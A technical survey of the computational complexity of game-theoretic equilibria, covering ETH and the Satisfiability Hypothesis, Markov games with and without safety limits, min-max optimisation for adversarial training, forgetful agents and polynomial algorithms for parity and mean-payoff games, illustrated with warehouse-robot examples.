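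Rubinstein's lower bound would hold even if algorithms for End-of-Line improved much more. If we assume only that no algorithm solves End-of-Line in time 2 to the power n<sup>1−δ</sup>, for any constant δ > 0, the same reduction still shows that games with N actions have no algorithm that takes time N to the power (log N)<sup>1−δ</sup>. A new algorithm would have to lower the power of n in the exponent to affect the bound, and dividing the exponent by (log n)<sup>100</sup> wouldn't be enough.

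But the refutation weakens the case for ETH for PPAD. In 2016 Rubinstein called a refutation unlikely because matching lower bounds exist for algorithms that treat the circuits as black boxes. Similar bounds hold for SAT when an algorithm can only test assignments, but they did not rule out faster algorithms that read the formula.

### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose replacing ETH with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. SH is the assumption that, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves SAT in time 2 to the power L<sup>1−ε</sup> for formulas of length L written as an "and" of clauses. The new algorithms are consistent with SH because they improve the exponent by less than any fixed power of n.

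Many lower bounds based on ETH survive under SH with a small loss. For example, one reduction turns a formula of size s into the problem of finding a round trip that visits every town once on a map with about s<sup>2</sup> towns and no crossing roads. ETH implied that no algorithm could solve this problem for n towns in time 2<sup>o(√n)</sup>, and SH still rules out time 2 to the power n<sup>0.49</sup>. SH can't replace ETH where logarithmic factors in the exponent matter. For one version of the clique problem, ETH ruled out time 2<sup>O(k)</sup>, which showed that the obvious algorithm, with time 2<sup>O(k log k)</sup>, was close to the best possible. SH is too weak to rule out 2<sup>O(k)</sup>.

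SH gives no lower bounds for Nash equilibria or other problems in TFNP in this way. To transfer a lower bound from SH to a problem, Brunner and colleagues need a reduction from 3-SAT to that problem. A polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to a total problem exists only if NP = coNP. Their method also permits slower reductions, which take time 2 to the power O(s<sup>α</sup>) for some α < 1. Such a reduction wouldn't imply that NP = coNP, but it would still give every unsatisfiable formula of size s a proof of unsatisfiability that we could check in time 2 to the power O(s<sup>α</sup>), which is far less than the new algorithms need.

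The translation above goes from End-of-Line to SAT, so a fast algorithm for SAT would give one for End-of-Line, and a lower bound for End-of-Line would give one for SAT. An algorithm for 3-SAT that took time 2 to the power n<sup>0.9</sup> would refute both SH and ETH for PPAD. ETH for PPAD therefore implies SH, but nobody can derive ETH for PPAD from SH.

### The new algorithms at practical sizes

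These hypotheses concern arbitrarily large inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider computed how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The main version needs at least 2 to the power 10<sup>10</sup> variables. A variant in an appendix tries every assignment for formulas with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms, so no computer could store a formula on which either version saves any work.

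*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier ones. After several improvements, the algorithm's proved bound for counting satisfying assignments beats theirs from about 2<sup>420</sup> clauses if there are as many clauses as variables. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that it beats them only from about 2 to the power 8.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> variables. Majdoddin also calculates that, even with better constants, no algorithm with the same grid-like structure can beat the earlier ones below about 2<sup>6,000</sup> variables.

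## How hard is it to find equilibrium policies, with and without safety constraints?

The games so far have lasted a single round. Robots that share a warehouse meet again and again, and what they do now affects the situation they face next. A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, models this with

- a finite list of states;
- a finite list of actions for each player;
- a reward for each player, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions;
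- probabilities for the next state, which also depend on the state and on everybody's actions.

In a discounted Markov game, each round counts γ times as much as the one before, for some γ between 0 and 1. A player who earns r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, r<sub>3</sub> and so on has a total of r<sub>1</sub> + γr<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>r<sub>3</sub> + …

A stationary policy chooses actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose two robots share a trolley, and in each round the robot that has it either keeps it or passes it on:

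| Action | Robot 1 earns | Robot 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 keeps the trolley | 1 | 0 |
| Robot 1 passes it to robot 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Robot 2 keeps the trolley | 3 | 1 |
| Robot 2 passes it to robot 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let γ be 3/4. If robot 2 always keeps the trolley, robot 1 should pass it on, to earn 3 in every later round. But if robot 1 always passes, robot 2 should pass too, because it earns 3 each time the trolley comes back. If robot 2 always passes, robot 1 should keep the trolley. And if robot 1 always keeps it, robot 2 should keep it too, which returns us to the first case. So no stationary equilibrium exists without randomisation.

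There is a randomised equilibrium in which robot 1 passes with probability 2/3 and robot 2 with probability 5/12. If robot 2 always keeps the trolley, it earns a total of 1 + 3/4 + 9/16 + … = 4. If it passes, it earns nothing in this round and expects 16/3 from the next round on, and 3/4 of 16/3 is also 4. Robot 2 is therefore indifferent between keeping and passing, and robot 1 is indifferent for similar reasons.

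Fink and Takahashi proved that every finite discounted Markov game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies (recounted in Hansen and Nie, 2025, *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*). Takahashi's argument starts from any guess at the players' policies and the value of each state to each player. The next step updates the values by looking one round ahead and replaces the policies with ones that are best for the guessed values. A guess that this step can leave unchanged is an equilibrium. As in Nash's proof, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a guess exists.

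A proposed equilibrium is easy to check. Once we fix the other players' stationary policies, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-agent planning problem, which linear programming solves. At least one best reply is always stationary, so the player can't gain by remembering the past.

### One state

If a Markov game has only one state, actions don't affect the future, and the players can repeat the solution of a single round forever. Finding a Nash equilibrium for two players is then the familiar PPAD-complete problem, but finding a coarse correlated equilibrium is easy. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution, as in a correlated equilibrium, but each player must decide whether to follow the mediator before seeing its own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains on average by choosing its own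 action instead.

Suppose two robots meet at a doorway. If one goes through while the other waits, the first earns 2 and the second earns 1. If both go or both wait, they earn nothing. A mediator can toss a coin to decide who goes, which gives each robot 1.5 on average. If one robot ignores the coin while the other follows it, the first averages 1 by always going or 0.5 by always waiting, so neither gains by ignoring it.

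Let z(go, wait) be the probability that the mediator sends robot 1 through and makes robot 2 wait, and so on. Robot 1 doesn't gain by always going if

2z(go, wait) + z(wait, go) ≥ 2z(go, wait) + 2z(wait, wait).

This is a linear inequality in the four unknown probabilities, and so are all the other conditions, so linear programming can solve them. In a Nash equilibrium, the robots randomise independently. If they go with probabilities p and q, then z(go, wait) = p(1 − q), and the conditions contain products of unknowns, which linear programming can't handle.

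### Several states

With more states, coordination no longer makes the problem easy. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that even stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to find. The problem again involves products of unknowns, because a player deciding whether to deviate must consider the value of the next state. That value depends on the policy we are trying to find, since a stationary policy must use the same probabilities in every later round.

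The proof uses turn-based games, in which only one player acts in each state, as in the trolley game. A mediator has nothing to coordinate in these games, so if each player follows its own part of a coarse correlated equilibrium, the result is a Nash equilibrium. It is therefore enough to prove that stationary Nash equilibria of turn-based games are hard to find.

In this proof, the gates of a circuit become states. For example, to build a NOT gate, let player 1 choose action 1 in state u with probability p. In state v, player 2 can either take a fixed reward (action 1) or move to u (action 0), where it receives a reward only if player 1 chooses action 1. Player 2 therefore moves to u when p is close to 1, giving output 0, and takes the fixed reward when p is close to 0, giving output 1. Each gate takes only a few rounds, so discounting doesn't make its rewards negligible.

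The result holds for two players, γ = 1/2 and some fixed error ε, if equilibrium requires that no player can gain more than ε by deviating, whatever the starting state. A weaker requirement is that no player can gain more than ε on average over a given distribution of starting states. Under this weaker requirement, Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness when the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of states. For a fixed error, they had to assume the PCP conjecture for PPAD, which OpenAI's model has since proved.

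In *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) independently proved that finding equilibria in turn-based games is hard, though their proof needs many players. They also showed that finding an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium is in PPAD for any number of players, so adding states doesn't take the problem out of PPAD. For turn-based games whose rewards have additional structure, they found polynomial-time algorithms.

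Coarse correlated equilibria coincide with Nash equilibria in turn-based games, but they are also hard to find in some games where the two can differ. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proves this for games in which both players' actions affect the rewards in each state, but only one player, the controller, affects which state comes next. Finding a coarse correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player.

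In their proof, the other player's actions give the value of each wire, and that player earns 1 for matching the controller. If the controller nearly always chooses the same action, the other player must nearly always choose it too, since it could otherwise gain by leaving the mediator. The controller's choice depends mainly on how good the next states are, and these states are arranged so that it follows the gates. The problem becomes easy if the controller doesn't affect the rewards, because we can then solve each state separately for the other players and plan the controller's route afterwards.

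### Precision and the number of players

The first hardness proofs gave no specific value of ε. Hansen and Nie reduce from Pure-Circuit to prove that finding a stationary ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is PPAD-hard for every ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006. The bound assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that totals are multiplied by 1 − γ, so that earning 1 in every round gives a total of 1. Their proof is much simpler than an earlier one because Pure-Circuit stays hard even when the wires can be split into two groups so that every gate has its inputs in one group and its outputs in the other. Each player can then control one group.

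An error of 0.0006 is small, and the theorem leaves open whether errors of, say, 0.01 are easy to achieve. For polymatrix games with two actions per player, the corresponding threshold is 1/3.

Hansen and Nie also proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is in PPAD, and therefore PPAD-complete. If all the numbers in such a game are fractions, at least one stationary equilibrium also consists of fractions, like the 2/3 and 5/12 in the trolley game. In some three-player games, every stationary equilibrium involves irrational numbers, so the exact problem is no longer in PPAD.

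With four players, finding an exact equilibrium is SQRTSUM-hard. SQRTSUM is the problem of comparing a sum of square roots of whole numbers with another whole number. For example, √2 + √21 is about 5.997, just under 6. With many square roots, the two sides can be so close that it is unclear how many digits we need to compute to tell which is larger. A designer who accepts a small error avoids this difficulty. The approximate problem is in PPAD, but it is still PPAD-hard.

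### Policies with a clock or a shared random number

A policy that may change from round to round is much easier to find. Suppose the trolley game ends after a known number of rounds. In the last round, each robot should keep the trolley, since 1 is more than 0. With two rounds left, robot 1 gets 1 + 3/4 = 1.75 by keeping it and 3/4 × 3 = 2.25 by passing it to robot 2, who will keep it. So robot 1 should pass. Working backwards in this way gives a complete plan:

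| Rounds left | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | keep | keep |
| 4 | keep | pass |
| 3 | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | keep |
| 1 | keep | keep |

The plan goes through the same cycle of replies that prevented a stationary equilibrium without randomisation. It can keep cycling because each row only has to be a good reply to the rows below it.

This method, backward induction, also works for games that never end. After ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) rounds, all later rewards have a total weight of at most ε, so the players can behave in any way from then on. With γ = 3/4 and ε = 0.01, planning 19 rounds is enough.

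If several players act at once, each state in each round is a one-round game in which the values of the next states are already known. Linear programming finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of that game. Finding a Nash equilibrium is still PPAD-hard, so a clock helps only if the designer also accepts a mediator or the game is turn-based. The agents also have to agree on the round number and store a separate rule for each round, and there are about 4,600 rounds when γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.01.

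The players can also coordinate by drawing a single random number at the start, which determines the stationary policy each of them follows. Farina and colleagues point out that policies coordinated this way are easy to find if one player controls the transitions. That player alone determines how often the game visits each state, and its total reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, which standard learning algorithms can handle. The resulting policies don't count as stationary coarse correlated equilibria because the shared number links the players' behaviour in one state to their behaviour in another.

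The following table compares these options for general Markov games, except in the last row:

| Policies | Finding an approximate equilibrium | What the agents need at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary and independent | PPAD-complete | The current state |
| Stationary with a mediator | PPAD-complete | A new shared random signal in every round |
| Dependent on the round, with a mediator | Polynomial time | A shared signal and a clock |
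| Dependent on the history, with a mediator | Polynomial time | A shared signal and a record of past play |
| Stationary, chosen by one shared random number | Polynomial time if one player controls the transitions | The shared number |

### Learning instead of computing

Backward induction requires knowing the rewards and transitions. If the agents have to learn these by playing, Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a round-dependent coarse correlated equilibrium. Earlier algorithms either needed exponentially many attempts in the number of players or gave policies that depend on the history. The new one needs a number of attempts proportional to

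S<sup>3</sup>A / ((1 − γ)<sup>10</sup>ε<sup>3</sup>),

up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A is the largest number of actions any player has. With 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, so polynomial does not mean practical here. The agents must also share random bits.

Many systems instead train each agent on its own experience and treat the other agents as part of the environment. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes that this is correct when the other agents' policies stay fixed, but not when they are learning too.

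*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies agents that share no random bits and never see one another's policies. If such agents play T episodes, their average behaviour is a mixture of T combinations of independent policies. Assuming ETH for PPAD, the paper proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a coarse correlated equilibrium of this form if the error has to shrink polynomially with the size of the game. This holds for every fixed discount factor γ and every polynomial limit on T.

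The lower bound is consistent with the success of backward induction. A mediator who tosses a coin in each of 100 rounds chooses among 2<sup>100</sup> possible plans, far more than independent learners could play one after another.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also give an algorithm for independent learners whose error after T episodes falls as T<sup>−3/(3H + 1)</sup> in games with H rounds. In discounted games, H needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the target error, so the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. Reaching an error of 0.01 in a game with 19 rounds would still take about 10<sup>39</sup> episodes, ignoring constants.

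Copying experts who already play an equilibrium avoids the search, but opponents may exploit the copies. Bergerault and colleagues show that this risk is limited if each expert's policy is the best one whatever the others do, though most games have no such policies. When they do exist and n agents copy them with an average error of ε, no agent can gain more than about nε/(1 − γ)<sup>2</sup> by deviating. For two agents, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 0.2, while the total reward can be as high as 10.

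### When players have too many strategies

Correlated equilibria are more demanding than coarse correlated equilibria because they must also deter players from deviating after seeing the mediator's recommendation. If the input lists every action, linear programming finds either kind. Listing every policy is impractical when a policy covers many states, since ten actions in each of 50 states allow 10<sup>50</sup> deterministic policies.

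Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, study games in which each player's strategy is a point in a region such as a d-dimensional cube. They prove it is PPAD-hard to find a correlated equilibrium with polynomially many recommendations and an error that shrinks polynomially with d.

The proof uses an imitation game in which player 1 chooses a point x and player 2 chooses a point y. Player 1 loses the squared distance between x and y. Player 2 loses the squared distance between y and f(x), where f is a function whose fixed points are hard to find. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends a point to each player, and that point must be the average of the player's possible targets given the recommendation. Each recommended x is therefore an average of points y, and each recommended y is an average of points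 f(x), so each recommended x is an average of values of f at recommended points. Anagnostides and colleagues call such a collection of points a fixed set.

A fixed set may contain no fixed point. The function f(x) = 1 − x swaps 0 and 1, so these two points form a fixed set, although the only fixed point is 1/2. We can prevent this by slowing the function down, moving only 1% of the way from x to f(x). This maps 0 to 0.01 and 1 to 0.99, so 0 and 1 are no longer averages of the new values, and 1/2 is the only fixed set left. In general, the proof runs several copies of f at once, each slowed by a different amount, and shows that a small fixed set for all of them must contain an approximate fixed point of f.

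A designer can still settle for a weaker equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibria remain easy to find in these games, and so do equilibria that rule out only simple deviations, such as those that change every recommendation by the same linear rule. However, an agent may then gain from a more complicated deviation. For games in which players take turns with hidden information, such as poker, the complexity of finding correlated equilibria is still an open question.

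### Safety limits

Designers may want to limit how often robots collide, how much power they draw together, or how long they block an aisle. Bernasconi and colleagues study such limits in generalised games, where one player's permitted strategies depend on what the others do. They prove that finding even a coarse correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete. In such an equilibrium, each player stays within the limits in expectation, and no player can gain by abandoning the mediator's plan for a strategy that also keeps it within the limits in expectation.

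The proof turns correlated behaviour back into independent behaviour. In a simplified version, X and Y play a zero-sum game where B(x, y) is the payoff to Y. The only constraint is that X must choose each action with the same overall probability as Y. Let h be the mixed strategy with these probabilities, and let b be the average payoff to Y under the mediator.

1. If X leaves the mediator, it must still match the probabilities of Y, so h is its only permitted strategy. This would give Y a payoff of B(h, h). X doesn't gain by leaving, so b ≤ B(h, h).
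2. Y may leave for any strategy y, which would earn B(h, y). Y doesn't gain by leaving either, so b ≥ B(h, y).

Together these give B(h, h) ≥ B(h, y) for every y, so h is a best reply to itself. In rock-paper-scissors, h must give each action probability 1/3. For a general payoff table B, finding a strategy that is a best reply to itself is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game, so solving the game with this one linear limit is PPAD-hard. Without the limit, it is an ordinary zero-sum game, which linear programming solves efficiently.

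Because this game lasts only one round, giving the policies a clock or a memory wouldn't help, but changing the limits may. The difficulty in the example comes from a limit that ties X's choices to Y's. If each player's costs depend only on its own actions, its permitted strategies no longer depend on what the others do, and all the conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium are again linear. So a designer can make the problem easier by replacing the rule "the two robots together may draw at most 10 kilowatts" with a limit of 5 kilowatts for each robot. This wastes some capacity, since one robot can't use what the other leaves over.

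If the designer accepts a fixed error, both in the limits and in what players can gain by deviating, an algorithm from 2023 finds an equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time. Bernasconi and colleagues show that this running time is close to the best possible if ETH for PPAD holds, even for a constant number of players. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, as is finding the equilibria with extra requirements discussed earlier.

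### Training against an attacker

In adversarial training, a neural network learns to classify inputs that an attacker has altered. The designer chooses weights y to make the loss f(x, y) small, and the attacker chooses alterations x to make it large. Since finding a global solution is too hard, theorists look for a local one, where neither side can change f noticeably in its favor by a small step. Such a point is a fixed point of gradient descent-ascent, which adjusts y to decrease f and x to increase it.

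The two movements can lead away from a solution. If x and y are numbers between 0 and 1 and f(x, y) = (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2), the only solution is x = y = 1/2. But with a step size of 0.1, each step increases the squared distance from this solution by 1% until the path hits the boundary. Other methods solve this small example easily, but the question is whether any method works for all smooth functions.

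According to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that finding local solutions is PPAD-complete. Their hardness proof requires a joint constraint on x and y. The 2024 paper shows that if the two sides have different constraints, the problem is hard even when f is bilinear, meaning linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x. The game between X and Y above is of this kind, since only X has a limit.

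A joint constraint makes the problem hard by keeping x and y close together. Let F assign a direction to each point, and let f(x, y) be the inner product of F(x) and x − y. The downhill direction for y is exactly F(x), and the uphill direction for x is almost F(x) when x is close to y. The two opponents therefore try to move in almost the same direction, and they stop only where neither can move any further along F. Finding such a point is a PPAD-hard fixed-point problem.

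Adversarial training normally has no such joint constraint, because an attacker may change each pixel by a fixed amount whatever the weights are. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is PPAD-hard even without a joint constraint, when every coordinate of x and y can be any number from 0 to 1.

The proof starts from Pure-Circuit and represents each wire by several pairs of variables, with one variable in each pair for each side. The wire has value 1 if the two sides are far apart and 0 if they are close together. A gate can fail because the two sides stay close together when they should separate, so the construction embeds a second PPAD-hard problem in each gate, and a failed gate gives a solution to that problem. Every local solution therefore solves either Pure-Circuit or the second problem.

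Minimising a function is much easier than solving a min-max problem, since finding a point where gradient descent stops is hard only when the allowed error ε is exponentially small. For min-max problems, Bernasconi and Castiglioni rule out any algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of variables and 1/ε, unless P = PPAD. Gradient descent always makes progress on one quantity, but in a min-max problem each side can undo the other's progress.

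The hard functions encode circuits, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular network is hard to train. But it does mean that no training method can guarantee a local solution in polynomial time for all smooth losses. A designer who needs a guarantee can restrict the attacker, for example to choosing probabilities for a fixed list of alterations. The average loss is then linear in these probabilities, and algorithms with polynomial guarantees exist for problems that are linear, or more generally concave, in the attacker's variables. However, the network is then trained only against the alterations on the list.

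### An agent that forgets

A single agent can face similar difficulties if it doesn't remember what it has already seen. Suppose a robot passes two junctions that look the same, and can't tell which one it is at. It earns nothing by turning off at the first, 4 by turning off at the second, and 1 by going straight on at both. Its policy has to be the same at both junctions, so let p be the probability of going straight on. The robot earns

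4p(1 − p) + p<sup>2</sup> = 4p − 3p<sup>2</sup>

on average. The maximum is 4/3, at p = 2/3. This is a version of the absentminded driver problem.

In general, the average reward of a forgetful agent is a polynomial in its action probabilities. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde et al., 2023) proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard. A short reduction from SAT shows why. The environment picks a clause at random, and the agent sets the clause's variables one at a time. The agent sees which variable it is setting, but remembers neither the clause nor its earlier answers. It earns 1 if its answers satisfy the clause. A policy without randomisation is then an assignment, and some policy always earns 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

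An equilibrium is a weaker goal, requiring only that the agent can't gain by changing its action at one decision while it expects to follow its policy at all the others. Such a policy always exists, because it corresponds to a point where gradient ascent on the polynomial stops. Finding one is CLS-complete, but gradient ascent is fast when moderate errors are acceptable.

But an equilibrium can be much worse than the best policy. For the formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c), let a, b and c stand for the probabilities that the robot sets each variable to true. Its average reward simplifies to

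(2 + b(1 − a))/3.

If it always sets a to true and b to false, it earns 2/3. If it changes only a or only b, it still earns 2/3, so this is an equilibrium. If it changes both, it earns 1.

Designers can avoid this problem by giving the agent a memory. If the robot at the junctions can count to two, it goes straight on at the first and turns off at the second, which earns 4 instead of 4/3. For an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done, backward induction finds the best policy in time polynomial in the number of possible histories. That number can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, so planning with complete memory is easy only when there are few enough histories to list.

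## How hard is it to compute a controller that wins against every environment?

A designer often can't predict what forklift drivers, customers or faulty sensors will do, so the controller has to meet its specification whatever they do. Computing such a controller from a specification is called reactive synthesis. The usual approach treats the task as a game on a graph between the controller and an environment whose only aim is to make the controller fail.

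In a parity game, the controller and the environment move a token around a finite directed graph. Each vertex belongs to one of them, and its owner chooses where the token goes next. Each vertex also has a whole number called its priority. The game never ends, so some priorities come up infinitely often. The controller wins if the highest of these is even.

Suppose a robot should keep delivering parcels, and should sooner or later stop getting in the way of the forklifts:

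| Place | Who chooses the next place | Priority | Possible next places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Robot | 1 | Ramp, crossing |
| Ramp | Robot | 1 | Counter |
| Counter | Environment | 2 | Depot, ramp |
| Crossing | Environment | 3 | Crossing, depot |

The robot delivers parcels at the counter. If it returns there forever but visits the crossing only finitely often, the highest recurring priority is 2 and the robot wins. If it returns to the crossing forever, the highest recurring priority is 3 and it loses.

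Suppose the robot always goes from the depot to the ramp. To check this strategy, we delete the edge from the depot to the crossing and look at the cycles that remain. A token that starts at the depot, the ramp or the counter can only follow the two cycles depot → ramp → counter → depot and ramp → counter → ramp, in any order the environment chooses. The highest priority on both cycles is 2, so the robot wins from these three places. From the crossing, the environment wins by keeping the token there forever.

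If the way from the depot to the ramp is closed, the environment wins wherever the robot starts. At the counter, the environment sends the robot to the depot. The robot then has to go to the crossing, where it stays.

### Somebody always wins

Parity games are positionally determined, which means that from every starting vertex, one side has a winning strategy that needs no memory. Such a strategy makes the same choice each time the token reaches a given vertex. The search problem is to name the winner for each vertex and give the winning strategies. A solution always exists, but it may not include a winning controller. With the ramp closed, it consists of a strategy for the environment.

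That strategy is still useful, because it proves that no controller can work. If a supplier falsely claims that a safe policy exists, determinacy guarantees a short refutation. We can check either side's strategy quickly even when there are too many cycles to list. For a controller's strategy, we take each odd priority p in turn, delete all vertices with a higher priority, and check whether a vertex with priority p still lies on a cycle that the token can reach in the original graph.

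The question "does the controller win from this vertex?" is therefore in both NP and coNP, so it isn't NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

### Payoffs and chance

A specification may also ask for good performance. In a mean-payoff game, every move has a reward, and the controller tries to maximise its long-run average reward. Dorfman and Zwick (2026) recount in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that every vertex of such a game has a value. The controller can guarantee an average of at least this value, the environment can prevent it from getting more, and both can do so without remembering earlier moves.

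Parity games are a special case. In a game with n vertices, let a move from a vertex of priority p earn n<sup>p</sup> if p is even and −n<sup>p</sup> if p is odd. One visit to the highest priority on a cycle then outweighs everything else on it. In the warehouse, priorities 1, 2 and 3 earn −4, 16 and −64. The cycle through the depot, ramp and counter averages (−4 − 4 + 16)/3 = 8/3, and the shorter cycle through the ramp and counter averages 6. The environment prefers the first cycle, so the depot, ramp and counter each have value 8/3. This value is positive because the robot wins from those three vertices, and the crossing has value −64.

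In a simple stochastic game, some moves are random and the controller tries to reach a target. Suppose a robot tries a slippery ramp. Half the time it reaches the target, and otherwise the environment either sends it back to try again or puts it on a route that succeeds with probability 1/3. Let a be the probability of success at the ramp and e the probability when it is the environment's turn. Then

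a = (1 + e)/2 and e = min(a, 1/3),

which gives a = 2/3 and e = 1/3.

Mean-payoff games reduce to discounted games with a discount factor very close to 1, and these reduce to simple stochastic games. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou give a direct polynomial-time translation from parity games with random moves to simple stochastic games in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*. A fast algorithm for simple stochastic games would therefore solve all the games above.

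These games, like discounted games, all belong to UEOPL, the class of problems with a single line along which a potential rises. But nobody has found a reduction from UEOPL to these games, and since November 2026 there has been good reason to think none exists.

### From exponential to polynomial time

Engineers have long used strategy iteration. It starts with any strategy for the controller, computes the environment's best reply, and changes the controller's choices wherever this improves the result. The method is fast in practice but can take exponentially many rounds.

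In 2017, Calude and co-authors solved parity games with n vertices and d priorities in quasi-polynomial time, n<sup>O(log d)</sup>. Their method and its successors didn't seem to extend to mean-payoff games. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games, with and without random moves, that OpenAI's internal model found in autumn 2026.

At about the same time, Soleymani and Farina (2026) solved a more general problem in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. The problem is to find a fixed point of any function that never increases the distance between two points, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The equations for a and e define such a function. For example, changing both guesses by at most 0.1 changes the results by at most 0.1.

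With one coordinate, we can halve the range repeatedly, because the function always moves a guess toward the fixed point. With several coordinates, it may move some of them the wrong way. For example, the equations turn the guess a = 0.7 and e = 1 into a = 1 and e = 1/3, so a rises although its true value is 2/3. We can trust the direction only for the coordinate that is farthest from its true value, here e. If that coordinate moved even farther away, the function would have increased the distance to the fixed point. But we don't know in advance which coordinate that is.

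Soleymani and Farina keep a cube that contains the fixed point and, in each round, cut an eighth off its range in every coordinate, at one end or the other. About 520 rounds shrink the sides to 2<sup>−100</sup>. To choose an end, they only need to know whether the fixed point lies very close to one of them. They get weak hints by solving two smaller problems, each with at most half of the coordinates, and combine many hints by boosting, a voting method from machine learning. For d coordinates, a target distance ε and a function that shrinks distances by a factor of 1 − γ, the running time is at most log(1/(γε)) to the power O((log d)<sup>2</sup>). Applying the function repeatedly can take exponentially long when γ is tiny.

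They described finding a polynomial-time algorithm as a central open problem, and one followed within weeks. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that older polynomial algorithms may need more operations when the input numbers have more digits. A strongly polynomial algorithm limits the number of operations regardless of how many digits those numbers have.

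Part of OpenAI's algorithm handles the kind of clue described above, where only the direction for the farthest coordinate is reliable. It simulates a market of experts who each guess the true values of a few coordinates and bet on the directions. The algorithm chooses its queries so that the experts' total wealth never grows. If its final answer were badly wrong, the experts with correct guesses would have earned more than that total, which is impossible. There are exponentially many experts, but the algorithm can treat large groups of them alike.

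*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) adapts this method to functions that never increase distances. Its algorithm finds a point that the function moves by at most 2<sup>−q</sup>, in time polynomial in q and the number of coordinates. Known reductions turn this into polynomial-time algorithms for simple stochastic games, and so for mean-payoff and parity games. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games in which the players take turns.

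If any of these games were complete for UEOPL, the new algorithm would solve every problem in UEOPL in polynomial time and refute the cryptographic assumptions used to show that UEOPL is hard. Fearnley and colleagues doubted that the games are complete, and the algorithm gives that doubt much stronger support.

### Closing the gap between two strategies

For games without chance, Lu and colleagues give a strongly polynomial algorithm. It keeps one strategy for each side and computes what each guarantees. In the warehouse, a robot that plans to go from the depot to the crossing is guaranteed only −64. If the environment always sends the robot from the counter to the ramp, the robot can earn at most 6. The value at the depot, 8/3, lies between these bounds.

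In each round, the algorithm solves a fixed-point problem centred on the midpoints between these guarantees and uses the solution to improve both strategies. This at least halves the largest gap between the guarantees. The gap can't keep halving for long, because all possible gaps fall within a polynomial number of limited ranges. Once it is zero, both strategies are optimal. The algorithm uses discounted payoffs, with a discount factor so close to 1 that the same strategies are also optimal for long-run averages.

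Random vertices make the strongly polynomial version much slower. To remove one, the algorithm replaces it with an exit that has an unknown payoff x, and solves the simpler game without fixing x. Whenever it has to compare two numbers that depend on x, it solves the simpler game again at the value of x where they are equal, to learn whether the true x is larger or smaller. This roughly squares the running time for each random vertex. With k of them, the time is N to the power O(2<sup>k</sup>), where N is the size of the graph, so ten random vertices give an exponent of about a thousand or more.

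Even without random vertices, the algorithm is far from practical. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the market method's limit on the number of queries grows as d<sup>60</sup>, which is 10<sup>60</sup> for a game with ten vertices.

### Why strategy iteration is usually fast

Strategy iteration remains the practical choice, and Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, help explain its success. In their model, an adversary picks the graph and gives each move a reward between −1 and 1, and random noise then slightly changes every reward. They prove that variants of strategy iteration solve the resulting game in expected polynomial time, so games that make the method slow must have finely tuned rewards.

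An earlier result covered only games in which all vertices have the same value, and it guaranteed a fast solution with high probability rather than on average. Because the noise is part of the input, the user can't restart a slow run with new noise, and a few extremely slow cases could make the average running time exponential.

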